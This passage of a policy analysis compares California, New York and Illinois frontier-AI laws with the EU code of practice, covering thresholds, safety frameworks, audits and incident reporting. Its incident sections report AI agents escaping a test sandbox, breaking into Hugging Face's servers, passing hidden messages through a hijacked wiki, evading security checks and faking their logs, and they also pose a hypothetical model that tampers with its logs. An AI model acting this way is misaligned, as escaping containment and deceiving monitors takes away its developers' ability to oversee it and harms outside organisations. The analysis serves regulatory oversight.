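A state could also lower the threshold for some duties and not others. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, praised the draft California report for recognising that different AI policies merit different criteria for inclusion. On that principle, California could require incident reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, since reporting takes a company little work unless something goes wrong, and require safety frameworks only above 10^26. This would bring the models covered by incident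 reporting into line with the EU's. Wider coverage helps a regulator more for incident reporting than for the other duties, because the regulator would hear about more incidents.

### Letting a regulator designate models

Fixed numerical thresholds miss small models that turn out to be dangerous. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that reportedly cost about $6 million, legislators in New York and Michigan tried to cover cheap models directly. CSIS points out that New York's original rule for distilled models, since dropped, could have missed small models made powerful in other ways.

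The AI Office, unlike any state agency, can designate a model based on what it does, regardless of how its developer made it. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

The best argument for the legislature's choice is predictability. SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that let a company know before training whether it will be covered, and a company cannot foresee a designation that comes after release. Elected legislators are also more accountable than an agency. CSIS describes a route that needs their approval as longer but more democratic.

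A small but dangerous model could go uncovered for almost two years. If a company released one in February 2027, the model would miss the department's first report, and the earliest recommendation to cover it might come in January 2028. If the legislature then acted on the same schedule as it did with SB 53, which became law in September and took effect the next January, the duties would begin in January 2029. The legislature could act without waiting for a report, but it would still have to pass a bill for each new gap.

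That delay seems worse than the loss of predictability, especially if the power is narrow. A state could limit it by publishing the dangerous capabilities that justify designation, giving the developer notice and a chance to object, and letting each designation expire after a year or two unless the legislature confirms it. The state should also let the agency exempt models above the threshold, as the EU does, because otherwise the power could only expand the law's coverage.

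### California's review and the bill that may overtake it

Each year, the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider how simple the test is, whether a company can know its status in advance, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The uncertainty about Epoch's count suggests that outsiders can't easily verify the results of the present tests. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026. In August, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register, listed no report as filed.

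Other parts of the state government have moved faster. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations from a separate review by the state's Government Operations Agency. The recommendations include state baseline standards for "all AI companies", which taken literally would cover companies far below any of the present thresholds.

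On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. It would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 FLOPs, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the bill by a writer who supports it. "Large" developers would be those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Bauer-Kahan's page on the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The test would still apply to the developer rather than the model, but it would no longer exclude a company that spends heavily before it earns anything.

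Under AB 1, Ashdown would become a frontier developer in California, and probably a large one. Birchall would probably become a large frontier developer too, since a company that trains a model of that size is likely to spend more than $100 million a year. California would then cover nearly the same companies as the EU's stricter tier.

The bill would move California's list of catastrophic risks further from the EU's. Mowshowitz reports that the bill includes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The EU's code does not list this as a separate category. To match a European number, California would also give up the definitions it now shares with New York and Illinois, unless those states passed similar bills.

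## Safety documents, evaluations and audits

Companies covered by both EU and state rules have similar-sounding duties under each. They must write a safety framework, report on each new model and protect the model from theft. The main difference is that the states make companies publish most of their safety documents, while under the EU's code of practice, companies send fuller versions to the AI Office and the public may see only a summary or nothing.

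The table compares the code with the duties of large frontier developers under the state laws. In Illinois, the framework and audit duties start in 2028.

| Duty | State laws | Who receives or enforces it | EU code | Who receives or enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow one | Public, with redactions | Write, follow and update one | AI Office, unredacted; public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
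| Report on each new model | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments | Public, with redactions | Detailed report on why the risks are acceptable | AI Office; public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Outside evaluation | No duty, but disclose how far outsiders were involved | Public | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | AI Office, through the model report |
| Audit | Illinois only, every year | Public and state, with redactions | Internal assurance role; outside auditors where appropriate | The company's board |
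| Security of model weights | Describe practices and follow them | Public, in the framework | Meet a security goal with a minimum level | AI Office, through the model report |
| Internal use of models | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | State agency, in confidence | Part of risk assessment throughout a model's life | AI Office, through the framework |
| Whistleblowers | California and Illinois ban retaliation; New York's act has no such section | Reports to authorities are confidential | Yearly notice of company policy; no retaliation, as part of a healthy risk culture | Employees; AI Office reporting tool |
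| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | State attorney general | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission |

### What a safety framework must contain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must describe. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, and the company's use of outside assessors. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. Illinois and New York use the same ten subjects, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe them "in detail".

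The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) prescribes more than the state laws do. Under the code, a company must define tiers of systemic risk, justify its criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable, and outline the safeguards that each tier would need. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, a forecast that no state law requires.

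Under the code, companies also base their decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether they judge its systemic risks acceptable, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again.

Suppose tests show that a model gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon, and that the company's filters catch only some of the dangerous requests. In California, the company may release the model if its own framework allows it and it publishes a summary of the results. Under the code, it would first have to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it has justified to the AI Office. The company writes those criteria, so the strictness of the condition depends on how the AI Office interprets them. But the AI Office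 can at least object that they are too loose, and no state agency has that role.

The states and the EU both expect companies to revise their frameworks. The states require a yearly review, and a company that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The EU code requires an assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that the framework is inadequate. In the assessment, the company must include any times it failed to follow its framework and explain why.

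### What the public sees and what the regulator sees

A company that signs the code must finalise its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the AI Office unredacted access to it within five business days of finalising it. The office can therefore have as little as a week with a new framework before the model is released.

The company must also send the office a report on the model before release. According to METR, the report covers the model's architecture and capabilities, the company's analysis of each risk, its safeguards and its reasons for judging the risks acceptable. The company has to publish a summary of the framework or the report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so it could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to publish for some models.

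Models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed are exempt from the publication duty, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This exemption makes a large difference for companies that release families of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as an example. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the two smaller models, its duties for those two become lighter.

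The state laws generally require developers to publish their safety frameworks. A developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. California's law does not require the developer to send the full text to the state, so state officials normally see only the published version unless they obtain more in a lawsuit.

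New York may move closer to the European arrangement. Its regulator can consider requiring developers to send their frameworks to the state, and such a rule could cover the redacted passages.

Publication and confidential filing each have a weakness that the other partly covers. Outside researchers, customers and journalists can criticise a published framework, and a company that quietly weakens it risks embarrassment. But companies know that attackers and opposing lawyers will read these documents, so they have good reason to leave out the most useful details. A confidential report can describe exactly how testers got round a safeguard, but its value depends on whether the AI Office has enough skilled people to read it, which is doubtful given concerns about its staffing. If a state accepted the European filing instead of publication, the public could no longer check a company's framework,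 and if the EU accepted a Californian framework in place of its own filing, it would lose detail. A better way to align the rules would be to let state regulators see the European filing as well as the published framework.

### Independent evaluators under the code

An evaluation tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Companies run most of these tests themselves. The code also requires signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company may skip this step only if the model is comparably safe to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

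The evaluators should get much more than an ordinary customer's account. Depending on what the risk assessment needs, and on what is compatible with security, their access may include:

- the model's activations, which are the internal signals it computes while working on an answer;
- its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering;
- a version with as few safeguards as possible.

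The last of these matters most for dangerous abilities. If a tester asks the public version for help with a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the filter works on that request, but almost nothing about what the model knows. According to METR, the code also recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. A company's most capable models should be evaluated by outsiders at least every six months.

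Many companies could end up using the exception for those that cannot find evaluators, because few organisations have both the skills and the security to do this work. The number depends on how much searching the AI Office accepts as reasonable.

Only the code requires outside evaluation. The AI Act does not mandate it, as CSIS points out, so a company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, could try to persuade the Commission that its internal tests are adequate.

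New York dropped its requirement for outside checks after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. In July 2025, California's legislature amended SB 53 to require developers to retain a third party, but it removed that requirement from the final text. Under the final law, developers must describe how they use third parties and state in each transparency report how far third parties were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

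### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois auditors will check whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework. CSIS counts Illinois among the states that require third-party evaluation, but an evaluator tests the model itself.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's final text, a company that newly counts as large has at least 90 days before the audit duty applies. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can limit note-taking.

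The Illinois audit covers only compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor could approve a company that had failed to report an incident, unless the company had promised in its own framework to report such incidents. Two law firm publications, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), wrongly present the audit as a check on compliance with the whole act.

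METR calls this a procedural audit. Suppose a company commits in its framework to run a particular test of each model's ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it, and to hold back any model that scores above 60%. The auditor checks that the company ran the test, that the model scored no higher than 60% and that the company published a summary. The auditor does not assess whether the test is any good or whether 60% is far too high.

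METR's description is mostly right, but section 10 also includes a duty that goes beyond it, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. If a company publicly says that its model gives no meaningful help with weapons, and the auditor finds internal results showing the opposite, the auditor can hardly report full compliance, so the audit may reveal something about the model's safety.

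The auditor's report must explain any material deviations from section 10 and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Even on request, officials get access to the report only "with redactions". The act exempts unredacted audit reports from the state's freedom of information law, although its audit provisions give officials no right to obtain them.

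The supply of auditors is another problem. Latham & Watkins expect the field to be small at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. If only two or three firms qualify, developers will be less able to pressure an auditor by threatening to hire another, but the state will also be less able to insist on a better one.

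The code has no equivalent to Illinois's yearly outside audit. It requires companies to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the risk processes are adequate, with help from external auditors where appropriate. An Illinois audit report would be useful evidence for that person. It could not replace the code's outside evaluators, because a company can follow its procedures fully and still misjudge its model.

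### Model weights and internal use

A model's weights are the internal values that training adjusts. Anyone who steals them has the whole model and can strip out its safeguards. The state laws require a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights and to follow that description. They set no minimum standard of protection, so a company that honestly described weak security and kept to it would comply.

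The code requires a company to define a security goal that names the kinds of attacker it will keep out. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who are not working for a state. METR notes that "insiders" here includes the model itself, which might copy its own weights out of the company. A company may also choose to defend against foreign governments, but the code does not require it.

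The states ask for more specific reporting on internal use than the code does. Large developers must normally submit risk summaries every three months. In California, the developer can specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. Public-records laws in all three states exempt these summaries.

The code covers the period before release as part of a model's life cycle. Companies must set trigger points during development, such as certain amounts of training compute, at which they run lighter tests. They must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. The AI Office sees the plan for these tests in the framework, but unlike the state laws, the code does not require quarterly reports on internal use.

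### Protection for employees who speak up

Regulators who see only what companies send them depend on employees to reveal what is missing. California protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

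California's law also makes it easier for employees to win a case. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

Illinois has similar protections and adds its emergency management agency to the authorities that employees can contact. The state also bans retaliation for disclosing any violation of the act in good faith, without specifying who may receive the disclosure. METR suggests this may protect employees who go to the press.

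Unlike California's law, New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, as CSIS notes, so employees in New York have to rely on general employment law. METR's overview is misleading on this point because it presents New York's duties as essentially the same as California's, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports.

Signatories to the code commit to telling their workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy. The code gives freedom from retaliation as an example of a healthy risk culture. The enforceable protection comes from the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which METR describes as covering employees whose contracts fall under EU law. California's statute will usually help an engineer in San Francisco more than the code will.

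### Three European duties the states left out

Unlike the duties discussed so far, three of the duties in Article 53 of the AI Act have no counterpart in the state frontier laws. Providers must give information to firms that build products on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

According to the European Commission, the code's transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. A state transparency report must list the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions, which gives firms that build on the model a little of the same information. But the report need not help those firms meet their own legal obligations.

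The state laws have nothing on copyright because they concern catastrophes.

The European summary of training content follows a template from the AI Office. A separate California law also requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, according to the official summary at the front of SB 53. The gap between the EU and California is therefore narrower than a comparison of the frontier laws suggests. The European summary and the California documentation might be worth aligning, but changing SB 53 would not achieve that.

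### Can one document serve both sides?

If Corley, the invented developer with $10 billion in revenue, has signed the code and wants a single framework for every regulator, it would do best to start with the European contents, which are more demanding. METR (2025) has released a sample framework that anyone may copy, whose headings, such as risk tiers, risk acceptance and estimated timelines to higher tiers, closely follow the code. Corley would then check its draft against the states' ten subjects and add anything missing on standards and on risks from internal use. It could send the full text to the AI Office and publish a redacted version for the states.

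Attorneys general in three states can hold Corley to whatever it publishes as its state framework. If Corley commits to running a certain cyber test every month because the AI Office favours it, and then misses a month, it risks a penalty in each state. Corley could argue that its sections on manipulation, though not the cyber test, fall outside the state framework, because the state laws define a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks.

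A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a separate, shorter document for the states. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, the month before California's law took effect, alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with separate documents can still use the same evaluations to support both. Legislators could reduce the need for a separate document by letting a company mark which passages of a longer one are its state framework.

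The voluntary frameworks that companies had published by November 2025 were some way from the code. The Future of Life Institute set five of them beside its measures, without giving scores:

| Company | Who decides on release | Audit | Channels for staff concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, then the board and a trust | Audits of the security programme at a higher safety level | Anonymous reports to the officer and the board |
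| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by a safety group; a board committee can reverse the decision | Independent security audits for highly capable models | A policy for raising concerns |
| Google DeepMind | Corporate governance bodies approve response plans | Mentioned only as an example of a safeguard | None mentioned |
| Meta | An unspecified leadership team | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| xAI | Not clearly defined | None mentioned | Reports to government agencies about imminent threats |

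The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

xAI is the most interesting case, because it has signed the code's safety chapter. That chapter requires an oversight body and an assurance role, and xAI's public framework had neither. This does not prove a breach. The code lets a company keep its European framework confidential, so xAI may have sent the AI Office a fuller one. Only the AI Office and the company can know.

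### What the scores measure

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, the supporting quotations and their reasons for each company on every criterion, making 780 judgements in all.

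Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, meaning who decides and who checks, where the median was 20% and the combined score 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

The benchmark for these scores comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and reflects what his team think AI companies should borrow from older industries. The scores don't measure compliance with the code or the state laws, so a company with 34% could in principle comply fully with California's law. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it.

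The scores on individual criteria are more useful here than the totals, because some criteria resemble duties in the code. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. The code requires companies to set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, and to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. Companies that relied on these frameworks in Europe would probably have had to add a good deal to them.

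The more worrying finding for the states is that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but a company that promised only to consider a pause has committed to very little. The state laws even give companies a reason to be vague, since only precise commitments create a risk of penalties. New York's requirement for detail gives its attorney general some basis for objecting to such wording. California could easily add the same requirement by copying two words from New York's law, which would bring its frameworks closer to the ones the AI Office receives.

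## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

The EU and the states may both expect a report when something goes wrong with a model, but they set different deadlines and require reports of different events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California officials said the state's law did not require OpenAI to report this, and lawyers doubt that the EU AI Act did either.

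### The deadlines

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. (The CSIS comparison lists 15 days for Illinois, but the statute sets 72 hours.) The Illinois deadline runs from when the company knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster, so a company that waits until it is certain may miss it.

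If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but does not set a deadline in days. The code of practice adds deadlines of 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

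The reports also differ in length. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. According to METR, the code also requires a company to analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and list its corrective measures. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

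### What counts as an incident

The three states share one definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

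The last category excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it is also the only category that does not require actual harm. They object to the harm requirement because a government will usually know about a mass-casualty event already, and it needs the information before the harm occurs.

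The table compares this definition with the code's categories.

| Event | Must the company tell the states? | Deadline in the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | Only if it involves catastrophic harm, or injury from loss of control or weight theft | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Only on the same conditions | 5 days |
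| Death of a person | Only if it results from weight theft, loss of control or a catastrophic risk | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Only if it involves catastrophic harm, or injury from loss of control or weight theft | 15 days |
| A model deceives its developer's monitoring, with no other harm | Yes, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | None that clearly applies |

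### A stolen model and a deceptive one

Suppose that thieves copy the weights of Corley's newest model on 1 March 2027, and Corley finds out the same day. Corley must tell the AI Office by 6 March, but it does not have to tell any of the three states, because nobody has been hurt. Even if Corley learns that the thieves want to build a biological weapon, the 24-hour rule does not apply, because it covers only critical safety incidents and the theft is not yet one. If someone uses the stolen model to injure a person in June, Corley must then report the theft to the states, three months after a warning would have been most useful.

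Now suppose nobody steals anything, but Corley's engineers notice that a model they use to write software has been altering its activity logs to hide that it gave itself access to restricted files. This happened during ordinary work, not a test, and no one was harmed. If the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, Corley has 72 hours to report it in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. The AI Office might regard the tampering as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline, but the code has no category for a model that misleads its developer without doing damage.

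The EU would hear about the theft and the states might hear about the deception, even if both set the same reporting deadline.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's own account of the intrusion. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, so it had reduced their usual safeguards and put them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out, left messages for one another, and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did less.

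The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found where the messages were and 700 joined the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees that agents in testing have reached the internet |
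| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but soon resumes testing |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
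| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, besides telling Hugging Face and the public. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to share its technical report with relevant government authorities. None of these statements mentions a formal incident report under SB 53 or the AI Act.

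### Whether California's law applied

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

The intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The models might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exclusion for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought a materially increased catastrophic risk was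 the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was so far from mass injury. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same doubt would have arisen under their laws had they been in force.

SB 53's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED therefore overstated it in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

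The argument that OpenAI should have reported became stronger after the hearing. An independent investigation published on 26 August by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies and faked parts of their own activity logs. That is close to the statute's wording about subverting a developer's monitoring. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. A court could still decide that one intrusion with limited damage does not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe, but the question is harder than it looked when Snow answered it.

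State attorneys general have mostly used older laws. Fifteen states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, and Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena and then sued on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

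### The AI Act's research exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, Küsters argues that the intrusion therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The main model was unreleased, the test was internal, and Article 55's duty to report applies to providers of models that are on the market. Küsters adds that the gap is structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

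This argument looks strong for the research model. OpenAI never planned to put it on the market, so it probably also falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. But if OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU in July, then testing it was not pre-market testing, and the exemption would not cover that model's part in the intrusion.

The Commission may not need to rely on the reporting duty. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code partly supports this theory, since signatories such as OpenAI agree to assess risks during development. But the Commission would still have to connect the failure to a model that the Act covers.

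The Commission has moved gradually. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with the two companies. The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later, after the intrusion was over. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which became public in October. According to Constantin, the Commission's first requests to leading developers included a question about whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

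Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own", even if the company has broken no other rule.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, though these might not open until January.

### Anthropic's incidents and a German wiki

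OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its records. On 23 July, Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 past test runs, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Anthropic found six runs, in three separate incidents, in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Meta disclosed similar behaviour by its agents. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these cases.

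Anthropic's April incident went unnoticed for about three months. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the company discovers the incident.

Officials have confirmed only one incident report to the EU, and it concerns a less serious event. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered the activity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed in early September that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. The filing date matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay.

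It is also unclear which duty OpenAI was meeting when it filed the report. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines obviously applied. OpenAI may have filed out of caution. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so filing one carried little risk for the company and does not settle whether the Act covered the agents.

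### What a shared form and deadline would have changed

A shared form would be easy to design. The states' four items would fit on the first page of a European report. A company could send that page to every regulator within 72 hours and add the longer European analysis later. This would meet every deadline except the EU's two-day one for critical infrastructure and the states' 24-hour one for warnings. California would hear about incidents up to 12 days sooner, and staff dealing with an emergency would have fewer deadlines to track.

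In the Hugging Face case, a shared form and deadline would have changed almost nothing. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role the day after it linked them to the attack, well within 72 hours. A company also has no duty to fill in any form if the event falls outside the definition of a reportable incident.

The deadline could have mattered under a wider definition that required a report whenever a model escaped its test environment. After the alert of 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, a day too late. If OpenAI had reported what its team saw in late May, even California's deadline would have given regulators almost four weeks before the agents ran that code. Regulators would still have had to understand a short notice and act on it, and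 the staff who let the evaluation continue in June might not have recognised a reportable event.

Arnold and Llerena propose widening the definition to include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. They would let companies report many of these events more slowly, or send a brief notice first and the details later. Regulators could still receive far more reports than they can read, since models often cheat on tests in small ways. Requiring reports only when a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission would avoid most of that. Under such a rule, Anthropic's 141,006 test runs would have produced three reports, which seems manageable for any agency.

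Even if the EU changed its definition, a company could still have to report an incident during a test to California but not to the AI Office. To prevent this, EU legislators would need to narrow the research exemption, or the Commission would need to find a lawful way round it. Küsters suggests that the Commission could use the code or guidance to clarify how companies should report such incidents. That would be quicker than amending the Act, but companies could argue that guidance cannot create a duty the Act excludes.

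Regulators may also have trouble passing reports to one another. The text of SB 53 in Counsel Stack lets California officials send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign regulators. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Having the company send the same form to each regulator itself would be simpler.

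Even a good incident form contains only what the company knows and is willing to write down. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded late May, when OpenAI staff first saw the agents online. The two organisations also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A regulator that wants to know why the company carried on testing needs the power to demand documents and question staff. Since August, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, while California's attorney general had to use a subpoena.

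## Whether signing the EU code should satisfy state law

In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to let companies satisfy the state's rules by signing either the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not accept the European part of the request, and OpenAI has since come to support stricter state laws. A narrower version of the proposal, which would require companies to follow the code and not just sign it, avoids several of the objections.

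### What OpenAI asked for

In a letter of 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, encouraged California to treat developers as compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP", meaning the EU's code of practice (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He proposed the same treatment for developers that make a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers.

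Lehane did not specify what such an agreement should contain, or what would happen if a company broke the code or withdrew from it. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code, and it had already committed to working with CAISI, so it could have claimed the exemption by either route without making any new commitments.

Some accounts understate the request. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) describes signatories as "presumptively compliant" under the proposal. A state can rebut a presumption with evidence of a breach, but Lehane did not suggest that states could do so here. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, attributes to the letter a sentence about "recognizing compliance" with other frameworks, but that sentence is not in the PDF OpenAI published.

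Lehane's argument comes down to four claims:

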